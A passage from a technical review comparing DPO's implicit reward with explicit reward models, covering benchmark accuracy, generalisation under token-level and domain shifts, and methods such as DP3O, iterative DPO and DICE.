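| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
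| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The design removes a weakness of the other two benchmarks. Each answer is the right choice for one prompt and a wrong choice for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred, say, the longest answer would get exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices. The DPO model's 55.4% means its implicit reward responds only weakly to the requested style.

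Despite this result, the model may still be able to write in a requested style. Its reference model had already learned to follow instructions and may have given the matching answer a higher probability. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability would then remove that ability from the score, as with the code pairs in RewardBench.

### What a gap between released models can show

The RMGAP results also show that comparing the best explicit reward model with a DPO model can be misleading. Skywork's model is 14.6 points ahead of Tülu 3's DPO model on pairs, but Tülu 3's explicit reward model is almost exactly halfway between them. About half of the gap is therefore between two explicit models. The other 7.3 points separate Tülu 3's explicit and DPO models, which are built on the same Llama model. This is better evidence against the implicit reward, although their training data may have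 differed.

Small changes in training data can have large effects on a DPO model's score. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, yet alpha scored 74.3% on RewardBench's Safety section and beta scored 61.0%. Both are DPO models of the same size, so neither the form of the reward nor the number of parameters can explain the difference.

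A model's purpose also affects its score. Developers usually release a DPO model to write answers, and its use as a reward model is a by-product. Developers of explicit reward models can choose data and settings to raise benchmark scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found possible signs of this with *RewardBench 2*, their harder successor to the original benchmark. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

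A leaderboard can still help in choosing a model to score answers if the test pairs resemble the intended use, but it can't establish that implicit rewards are worse in general. Comparisons between models trained on the same data test that better, but their results conflict. Explicit models did better in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, while the Tülu 2.5 DPO models lead by nearly 4 points on average on RM-Bench.

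### High accuracy and good training

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, precise instructions and questions with several correct answers. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% of these right. The top-ranked models are explicit reward models and language models prompted to act as judges.

Malik and colleagues tested whether DPO training gives an explicit reward model a better starting point. They added a scoring layer to Tülu 3 8B before DPO, after DPO and after a further stage of reinforcement learning, then trained each version on the same two preference datasets. The best model from each starting point scored 68.2%, 68.7% and 68.7%, respectively, so DPO made almost no difference to the explicit reward model's score.

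Reward models that score higher on the benchmark also tend to select better answers. In a test of 113 reward models, each selected the best of 16 answers to questions from several standard tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Benchmark accuracy was a much weaker guide to how well reward models worked in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO and measured the resulting policies on nine tasks. Reward models with very low accuracy produced poor policies, but accuracy above about 50% brought little further gain, and models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. Some of the most accurate reward models did badly because they came from a different starting model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues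 conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

Tülu 3 8B DPO, which scored barely above chance on RMGAP, averaged 60.3 on the same nine tasks, up from 54.1 before DPO. Most of the PPO runs with a reasonably accurate and compatible reward model ended with about the same average.

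## Why the two kinds of reward generalise differently

There are two main explanations for why implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same pairs differ in accuracy on new answers. One is that the implicit reward is harder to learn, because the model that computes it must also learn to write good answers. The other is that the implicit reward depends too much on the exact words of an answer and too little on its meaning. Experiments favour the second explanation, but it doesn't account for all the results. On some mathematics and code datasets, the implicit reward is more accurate than the explicit one.

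### Writing is harder than judging

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, just as checking a completed crossword is easier than solving it. Computer scientists call this a generation–verification gap. Lin and colleagues mention an earlier conjecture that learning to generate preferred answers, as DPO does, is harder than learning to distinguish them from less preferred ones.

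Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the most careful case for this view in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start from a puzzle about RLHF, whose reward model learns only from the preference data and so can't contain any information about preferences that DPO couldn't also extract. Sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgements either. Like Shi and colleagues, they prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policies under idealised conditions.

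In practice, training a separate reward model first helped. Swamy and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with human-written ones. DPO reached a win rate of 49.7%. They then trained an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs, used it to pick the best and worst of 25 new summaries for each post, and ran DPO on those. This reached 56.1% when it started from the same fine-tuned model as the first run, and 59.3% when it started from the DPO model. A second epoch of ordinary DPO reached only 52.2%.

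Their explanation is that a reward is usually a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, an idea that also underlies Shi and colleagues' theorem about sparse rewards. The policy has to take account of every way an answer could continue. In the simplest case, with $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the ideal score for a next token $a$ after a partial answer $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)}.$$

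DPO has to learn this sum from preference data, while an explicit reward model has to learn only $r$. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the explicit model should need less data. Reinforcement learning can then compute the policy without more preference labels. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

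Several results fit this explanation. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Judging summaries therefore seems to take less capacity than writing them.

Two other experiments used tasks in which writing should be about as hard as judging. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round with an explicit reward model raised it only to 23.2%. The second scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in order, with a hidden human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354 on this task and the extra round scored 0.352, so the advantage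 of the explicit reward model disappeared.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, likewise attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to the difficulty of generation. It reports that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. As a remedy, it proposes computing the implicit reward without the log-softmax, the step that turns a model's raw token scores into log-probabilities.

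This makes it plausible that an implicit reward is also worse at ranking. Swamy and colleagues report a lower likelihood on held-out preference pairs for DPO's reward (0.526) than for the explicit one (0.593). But likelihood depends on the size of the reward margins as well as on how many pairs a model ranks correctly, and they trained the explicit model at ten times DPO's learning rate. Their best-of-25 test is more convincing because it depends only on the order of the scores. The explicit reward also chose better summaries in that test, so its advantage seems real. It is less clear whether the difficulty of writing causes this advantage.

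### Judging without learning to write

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even if the policy remains very unlikely to write a correct one. Their proof constructs such a policy. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ for some positive $\delta$, leave the incorrect answers alone, and divide everything by the new total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The implicit reward is then

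$$\hat r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\delta-\beta\log Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ -\beta\log Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

The implicit reward is $\delta$ higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one, so its accuracy is 100% on any set of such pairs. But $Z(x)$ is at least 1, so the new policy is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to write a correct answer. With $\delta=\beta$, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy then solves it fewer than three times in a billion.

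A model that writes one token at a time can do this by leaving the probabilities of early tokens almost unchanged. It raises a token's probability substantially only when most of the answer has been written and the remaining step is easy to check.

The theorem is less reassuring for large margins. If the implicit reward of every correct answer exceeds that of every incorrect one by at least $\delta$, the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in Razin and colleagues' main experiments, a margin of only 0.3 raises the odds by a factor of about $10^{13}$. A policy that solved a problem once in a billion attempts would then solve it almost every time. Ordinary training often produces much larger margins, but only on the pairs in the data. A trained policy can still write poor answers because its implicit reward may be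 wrong about the many answers outside those pairs.

The theorem also concerns what an implicit reward can represent, while Swamy and colleagues' argument is about how many examples it takes to learn one. An experiment is a better test of their argument.

### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because it only requires confirming that each link exists. Finding a route is hard, and no known method stays fast as networks grow.

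Razin and colleagues generated ten-point networks, each with at least one such cycle, and described each one in a text prompt. The preferred answer to each prompt was an ordering of the points that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer was one that didn't. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on 200 more. They also had the implicit model's policy write one answer for every network in both sets.

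| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | Not applicable | 0 |

These are averages over three runs, and the results were similar for networks of 8 and 12 points, for different numbers of links, and for other learning rates and values of $\beta$. The implicit reward matched the explicit model even though its policy failed completely at the task. It should have done badly here if the need to learn generation held it back.

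The 1.3-point lead amounts to fewer than three of the 200 test pairs, and both models scored so close to 100% that the test wouldn't reveal a moderate difference in learning speed. The judging may also have been unusually easy. If the rejected orderings were random, about six of their ten links would have been missing from the network on average, so a model could reject most of them after checking only a few links. Still, the result shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even when the model writes poorly.

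### What this leaves of the case for RLHF

Razin and colleagues limit their rebuttal to the accuracy of reward models. They accept that a generation–verification gap may still explain why policies trained with RLHF often write better than those trained with DPO. Most of Swamy and colleagues' evidence is about this question, since it compares the summaries that policies write.

The Hamiltonian test illustrates their point, because after DPO the policy could recognise a cycle almost perfectly but couldn't write one. Producing cycles would require a further step that used the reward to search for good answers or to train the policy on its own attempts. RLHF includes such a step, unlike plain DPO. But the step could in principle use the implicit reward, so this argument favours more training with a reward rather than a particular kind of reward.

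### How one training step changes other rewards

To explain the difference in accuracy, Razin and colleagues calculate how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. They assume the model's hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the explicit model's scoring vector $u$ or the implicit model's output matrix.

With learning rate $\eta$ and the usual gradient weight $g$, the explicit reward changes by

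$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

The reward of $y'$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. The words affect the reward only through these representations. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should also gain reward, even if it shares no words with the original.

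For the implicit reward, every token of $y'$ interacts with every token of the two training answers:

$$\Delta\hat r(x',y')\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_w)\,\langle h'_k,h^w_j\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_l)\,\langle h'_k,h^l_j\rangle\Big).$$

Here $h'_k$ is the representation of the text before the $k$-th token of $y'$, and $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ are the corresponding representations for the $j$-th tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The coefficient $\rho$ is what makes the difference. For a training answer $v$ it equals

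$$\rho_{kj}(v)=\mathbf{1}[y'_k=v_j]-\pi_\theta(y'_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi_\theta(v_j\mid x',y'_{<k})+\sum_t\pi_\theta(t\mid x',y'_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<j}),$$

where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If they are identical, $\rho$ is positive and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. If they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, and this is most likely when either token would have been a natural choice in the other's place. A close match in meaning then lowers the reward of $y'$ instead of raising it.

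An invented example with one-word answers makes this concrete. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes", "sure", "no" or "nope", and a training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The step raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by one unit each. For the explicit model, suppose the representation is simply +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The changes in reward, in arbitrary units that differ between the two models, are:

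| Answer | Probability before | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred) | 0.4 | +0.8 | +2 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 | +2 |
| No (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | −2 |

The explicit model has learned that agreement is better, while the implicit model has learned that "yes" is better than "no". Because probabilities must sum to 1, the implicit model has also lowered the reward of "sure", but it still gives "sure" and "nope" the same reward.

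The example also suggests that the workshop paper's remedy, removing the log-softmax, would stop paraphrases from losing reward. Only the first term of $\rho$ would remain, so the rewards of "sure" and "nope" would stay at zero instead of falling. But with fixed representations, paraphrases wouldn't gain reward unless they shared tokens with the training answers.

### Answers made of unseen tokens

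Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that:

- hidden representations stay fixed during training
- every training answer is a single token
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly
- the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge

Both models end up ranking every training pair correctly. On pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training, but the explicit model can do much better. Let $u^*$ be the shortest vector that gives each preferred training answer a score at least 1 higher than the rejected one. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly.

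The accuracy is 50% because each token has its own row in the output matrix, and training on a pair changes only the rows of the two tokens in it. The rows of unseen tokens don't change. Their probabilities do, because the probabilities of other tokens change, but the probabilities of two unseen answers to the same prompt change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, like those of "sure" and "nope".

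The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If an answer's reward depends on a single row and training never changes that row, training can't teach the reward anything about that answer. Real training also changes the hidden representations, which all tokens share, and real answers contain many common words. The theorem is useful as an extreme case, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice. It also doesn't rule out every kind of generalisation. Razin and colleagues mention a result by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same.

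### Paraphrased agreement

For their first test that trained all of a model's parameters, Razin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset of questions about whether a language model agrees with various statements. They wrote four preferred answers that expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

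Both kinds of reward were 100% accurate on the original answers, even with 40 new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned to rank these paraphrases in the wrong order. The formula for $\rho$ suggests that raising the probability of "sure" after "In my view, the answer is" lowers the probability of other words of agreement in similar places, including "certainly". It also suggests that lowering the probability of "never" after "My judgement" raises the probability of other words of disagreement, including "nope". The paraphrase of the preferred answer therefore loses reward and the paraphrase of the rejected answer gains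 it.

The explicit reward models' success also fits the theory. Razin and colleagues calculated $u^*$ from the language models' representations before training. Ranking by $u^*$ ordered all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

This test is deliberately artificial. It used only two paraphrases of each kind, so it covered four combinations of answers, repeated for many prompts. Agreement and disagreement also had different opening phrases in training, which could have led the models to rely on wording. The reversal is real, because the results were consistent across language models, random seeds and training settings, but there is no reason to expect it to be this severe on ordinary data.

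### Rewording, translation and new subjects

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Both kinds ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly and reached a similarly low training loss, so a poorer fit to the training data can't explain any difference on new data.

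They then created token-level shifts, which change the words of an answer but keep its meaning. GPT-4.1 reworded the answers in 200 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, keeping as few of the original words as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 reworded answers found one whose meaning had changed. For domain shifts, which change the subject, they used the mathematics and code pairs of RewardBench and another set of mathematics pairs, RewardMATH. The table gives accuracies averaged over the six models.

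| Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded | Token-level | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | Token-level | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | Token-level | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Averaged by category, the explicit models are more accurate under token-level shift (66.5% versus 60.2%), but the implicit models are more accurate under domain shift (72.0% versus 62.1%). On reworded answers, the explicit model was ahead in all 18 comparisons between models with the same starting point and seed. On RewardBench code, it was never ahead by more than one percentage point.

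Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to token-level shifts. Implicit reward models are less accurate than explicit ones under such shifts, but they were already 10.6 points behind on the original wording. Accuracy under these shifts fell by an average of 8.7 points for the explicit models and 4.4 for the implicit models, so the gap narrowed. Rewording alone lowered both by about the same amount. The gap was smallest for French, although a French translation shares far fewer tokens with the English training data than an English paraphrase does. If reliance on familiar tokens fully explained the implicit models' lower accuracy, translation should have hurt them most.

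The paper's partial explanation is that ordinary held-out pairs are already a mild token-level shift, since new answers to similar questions use different words. That would explain why the implicit models start so far behind, but not why the gap in French is small. Perhaps these small models' representations match less well across languages than within English, which would reduce the explicit models' advantage.

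The large gap on held-out data is surprising because Lin and colleagues found almost none. They used about 170 times as many UltraFeedback pairs, which may explain the difference. A model trained on more pairs sees more ways of wording a good answer, so fewer of the words in a new answer are unfamiliar. If this explanation is right, reliance on wording would matter most when preference data are scarce, as Shi and colleagues observed when they reduced the number of pairs.

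### Why implicit rewards can win on code

The token-based explanation predicts that explicit reward models should have no special advantage under domain shift, but not that they should do worse than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better, and suggest that other factors also affect how the two generalise.

About three-quarters of the implicit models' average lead comes from RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit models were hardly better than guessing and their accuracy varied much more between seeds than on the other sets. The lead may therefore reflect some peculiarity of those 200 pairs rather than a general strength in mathematics. On RewardMATH, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate.

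The DPO models' lead on code is smaller but easier to understand. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only a token or two, and sensitivity to individual tokens could help a model detect the difference. An explicit model has to detect it from a single representation of the whole answer, which may barely change. If this is right, the same sensitivity would help when a small change in wording changes the meaning, but hurt when two answers say the same thing in different words. This explanation would also fit the DPO models' lead on RM-Bench, but neither experiment tests it directly.

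### Training on mathematics

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. They now counted RewardBench mathematics as a token-level shift, because the subject was the same, and UltraFeedback and code as domain shifts.

| Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | None | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | Token-level | 98.8% | 51.5% |
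| UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Reworded | Domain | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| French | Domain | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Spanish | Domain | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The study's most striking result is on RewardBench mathematics, where the two kinds of reward differed by 47 points in accuracy even though they were equally accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs.

The explicit models may have succeeded without understanding mathematics. Models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on only 1,000 pairs, are unlikely to check solutions correctly 99% of the time, and their accuracy was even higher on the other dataset than on their own. They may have learned a difference in style or structure that happens to separate right from wrong answers in both datasets. In that case, the result would still show that explicit rewards carry over a learned pattern better when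 the wording changes, but it would be weaker evidence that they carry over a preference for correct mathematics.

Under domain shift, explicit rewards averaged 50.5% accuracy and implicit rewards 51.7%, but these averages combine two different outcomes. On the four versions of UltraFeedback, neither kind of reward was better than guessing, so those results don't show which generalises better. On code, where both had learned something useful, the implicit reward was ahead by almost 14 points.

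### Ruling out other differences

The two kinds of reward differ in more than their sensitivity to tokens. Only the implicit reward involves a reference model, and only it uses the representations at intermediate tokens. Those representations might mislead a model because they describe an unfinished answer.

Razin and colleagues tested these possibilities by training two variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, an implicit reward without the reference model and an explicit reward that averaged the representations at all the answer's tokens. Both behaved much like the standard versions. The explicit variant was better under token-level shift, and the implicit one was as good or better under domain shift. So neither the reference model nor the intermediate representations seem to cause the gap. This evidence comes from a single language model, and they note that intermediate representations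 might still matter when the last token can reverse the meaning of an answer.

A third kind of reward model, the generative reward model, provides a more revealing comparison. It is given the prompt, the answer and then a question such as whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability of the token "Yes". Like an implicit reward, this reward uses the language model's ordinary token probabilities. But the token is always the same, so the words of the answer affect the reward mainly through the hidden representation.

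If sensitivity to the answer's own tokens is the problem, a generative reward model should behave like an explicit one, and it did. After UltraFeedback training, its accuracy was 71.4% on held-out pairs, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. After RewardMATH training, it reached 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics, against 51.5% for the implicit reward. It also ranked the paraphrased Persona answers perfectly. The generative models used a different loss, so the comparison isn't completely controlled, but it is good evidence that the problem comes from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words.

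This account also suggests another explanation for Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L scores depend on matching words, so a reward that relies heavily on specific words should lose nothing there. The explicit reward model's advantage could have disappeared for this reason, rather than because writing had become as easy as judging.

### What counts as an unfamiliar answer

The results on mathematics and code contradict any general claim that implicit rewards are worse out of distribution, meaning on data unlike their training data. Researchers have used that phrase for very different tests:

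| Study | What changed from training | More accurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | New datasets of chat, questions and summaries | Explicit |
| Lin and colleagues | News articles instead of Reddit posts | Explicit |
| Lin and colleagues | Answers to the same kind of prompt from other models | Explicit |
| Swamy and colleagues | Summaries written by the policy | Explicit |
| Razin and colleagues | Same answers in other words or languages | Explicit |
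| Razin and colleagues | Mathematics or code instead of chat | Implicit or equal |

The tests in which explicit rewards did better all stayed fairly close to the subject or task of the training data. A chat model's answer to an UltraFeedback prompt may have new wording, but it still answers a familiar kind of question. These tests are probably more like Razin and colleagues' token-level shifts than their domain shifts, although they change the content and quality of the answers as well as the wording.

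The boundary between the two kinds of shift is partly a matter of judgement. Razin and colleagues treat another mathematics dataset as a token-level shift, while Lin and colleagues would probably have called it a mixture, since the problems and the sources of the answers may both differ. Lin and colleagues didn't test code separately, so their larger experiments don't show whether the implicit reward would keep its advantage on code with more training data.

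## Using each kind of reward to train the next model

The implicit reward's lower accuracy matters most when developers use its scores to train another model. In the most detailed comparison so far, a policy trained on labels from an explicit reward model had a win rate about six points higher than one trained on labels from the implicit reward, though the implicit reward's labels still improved the policy. The implicit reward can also score an answer step by step, which ordinary explicit models can't do without extra training data.

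### A test with known preferences

To test against known preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B reward model on HH-RLHF and treated its scores as the true rewards. They used Bradley–Terry probabilities to relabel about 4,700 pairs, then trained DPO policies and explicit reward models on the new labels, starting from fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They later evaluated policies with the same "golden" reward model.

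On validation pairs, the explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. A second test used each reward to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers to a prompt, and the explicit model was more accurate at every number of answers. Zhang and colleagues show both results only as graphs.

The main text describes the same learning rate and batch size for both kinds of model, but an appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher and a batch twice as large for the explicit reward model. With one pass over 4,700 pairs, DPO took only about 73 small steps, so its implicit reward may be undertrained. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out tuning as a cause of the implicit reward's worse results.

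The formula for the implicit probabilities in this comparison also leaves out $\beta$. If the calculation did the same, then at $\beta=0.05$ every margin was 20 times too large and the probabilities were far too extreme. That wouldn't affect the choice of best and worst answers, which depends only on how the implicit reward ranks them. The explicit model also has an advantage because the golden reward is itself an explicit reward model, so the two compute their scores in the same way.

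### What better labels are worth

Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with each kind of reward. In each of three rounds, the policy generated eight answers per prompt for a third of the prompts, and they used the reward to choose a pair of answers to each prompt for the next DPO update. Their main score averages two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the dataset.

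Plain DPO scored 63.3%. Three rounds with implicit labels reached 66.8%, and three rounds with explicit labels reached 72.7%. The gain from implicit labels was a little over a third of the gain from explicit labels, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' smaller experiment on Gemma-2B. These results suggest that fresh answers help, but that much of the benefit of iterative training depends on which kind of reward is used to label them. Earlier work had mostly credited the fresh answers.

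### Memorising random labels

Zhang and colleagues propose that the implicit reward is worse, despite learning from the same pairs, because it is too flexible and fits noise in the labels. To test this, they took HH-RLHF training pairs and picked the "preferred" answer in each at random. These labels had no pattern to learn, so a model could lower its training loss only by memorising individual pairs. They left the validation labels unchanged.

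They trained both kinds of model from the same Pythia 1.4B checkpoint for three epochs, with the same optimiser and learning rate. The explicit model's training loss stayed near 0.693, the loss from random guessing, at every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. DPO's training loss fell to almost zero, but its loss on the validation pairs rose substantially.

This is good evidence that DPO memorises labels more readily under these settings, but weaker evidence about what each kind of model can represent. The implicit reward uses an output matrix with about 103 million parameters, which the explicit model replaces with a vector of about 2,000. But that matrix holds only about 7% of the model's parameters. If the rest of the network is also trained, an explicit model could probably memorise the labels too, given more time. The learning rate was also ten times that of the main DPO runs, so ordinary DPO may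 memorise much less.

Zhang and colleagues connect flexibility to accuracy with an error bound. Suppose a model chooses the best-fitting preference function from a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true one. With $n$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$, its average error is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where the error is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The proof counts the ways to be fooled. A wrong function at distance $\Delta$ from the truth fits all $n$ comparisons at least as well as the true function with probability at most $e^{-n\Delta/2}$. A larger class contains more wrong functions that might get lucky, so the guarantee is weaker.

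A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a larger error, and real networks aren't finite classes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem mainly describes how error scales with class size.

The bound also assumes that the class contains the true preferences, which is not the case under Gopalan and colleagues' theory of a too-narrow policy. Both problems can occur together. An implicit reward could fit any labels on the training pairs and still be unable to express the true reward on all possible answers, just as a high-degree polynomial can pass through any ten points but cannot match every point of a curve that has a sharp corner.

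However, they are unlikely to be the main problem in the same training run. A policy that is too narrow for its data will fit some training comparisons badly, but the policy in the random-label test fitted nearly all of its comparisons. Excess flexibility is the more plausible problem for full training of a large network on a limited dataset.

### Soft labels from an explicit model

DP3O, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses an explicit reward model to improve DPO without generating new answers. They first train the explicit model on the preference pairs, then use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner really is the better answer. DPO then trains on the soft label

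$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

instead of treating the winner as certain. The loss is the same as if a share $t$ of raters preferred the winner, so the implicit reward margin has a finite target whenever $t$ is below 1. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha=0$ relies entirely on the explicit model.

If $\hat p=0.75$ and $\alpha=0$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1. At a margin of 3, DPO would still push the margin up with a weight of 0.05, while DP3O would push it down with a weight of 0.20. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit and grow without limit, which can drive even the preferred answers' probabilities to zero. DP3O's downward push addresses this problem. The paper's own remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call d-DPO, trains the policy to match an explicit model's rewards directly.

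Soft labels also reduce random variation in the loss. If 75% of raters prefer one answer, a single rater's label will favor the other answer 25% of the time. Training on the true probability, 0.75, would remove this randomness. The explicit model's estimate $\hat p$ has its own errors, so soft labels help only if that model is accurate enough.

The table gives the results for Pythia 2.8B:

| Method | Against starting model | Against preferred answers | Average | Hours |
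|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| d-DPO | 79.5% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 |

DP3O is nearly 5 points behind iterative DPO on average and 8 points behind when judged against the dataset's preferred answers, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Iterative DPO also gained 11 points in its last round, so it might have improved further. DP3O achieves about half of iterative DPO's gain over plain DPO and takes 42% less time to train than iterative DPO. The two approaches also combine well, since three rounds of iterative training with soft labels reached 74.3%.

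The gains were smaller on larger models trained on UltraFeedback. DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues report a 2.5-point lead over the strongest baseline for Mistral, but d-DPO reached 16.6%, so the lead was 1.0 point. DPO lowered Llama's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 46.3% to 38.7%, while DP3O lowered it to 43.3%.

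DP3O's implicit reward was also more accurate than DPO's. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the policy's own ranking accuracy, and soft labels may not improve it. At $\beta=0.05$, a policy that fits a soft label of 75% shifts the log-probability gap between the two responses by 22 nats from the reference model's. If the reference model favors the wrong response by more than that, the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

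### When the labels are bad

Iterative DPO depends heavily on its reward model, as a test with flipped labels shows. Zhang and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of 30% or 45% and repeated the comparison. The figures are average win rates:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

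The 45% setting is extreme. Bradley–Terry labels are random, so about 30% of them already disagreed with the golden reward's order before any flipping. After flipping, only about 52% agreed with it.

DP3O's 39.9% in this setting is less impressive than the contrast with iterative DPO suggests. Its answers beat the starting model's only 54% of the time, so training had improved the model only slightly. Iterative DPO's win rate against the starting model fell to 24% after one round and 17% after three, probably because it picks the highest- and lowest-scored of eight answers, where a bad reward model's errors are largest, and then trains on that choice as if it were certain. The 30% setting is stronger evidence for DP3O, which was 10 points ahead of DPO and 5 ahead of iterative DPO there.

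### Models that label their own answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues call their self-labelling method DICE. Each round uses the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of the model's own answers to each prompt, then trains on these pairs with DPO, using the current model as the new reference. The next round computes the implicit reward by comparing the updated model with the previous one.

Adding the length penalty and including some of the original preference pairs in the training data keep the process stable. The penalty is set so that winning and losing answers have about the same average length. The original pairs ensure that the model doesn't only reinforce its own judgements.

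They compared DICE with two other ways to continue training. One was more DPO on the original pairs, and the other was to ask the model itself to grade its answers from 0 to 5. The table gives win rates after two rounds, corrected for length:

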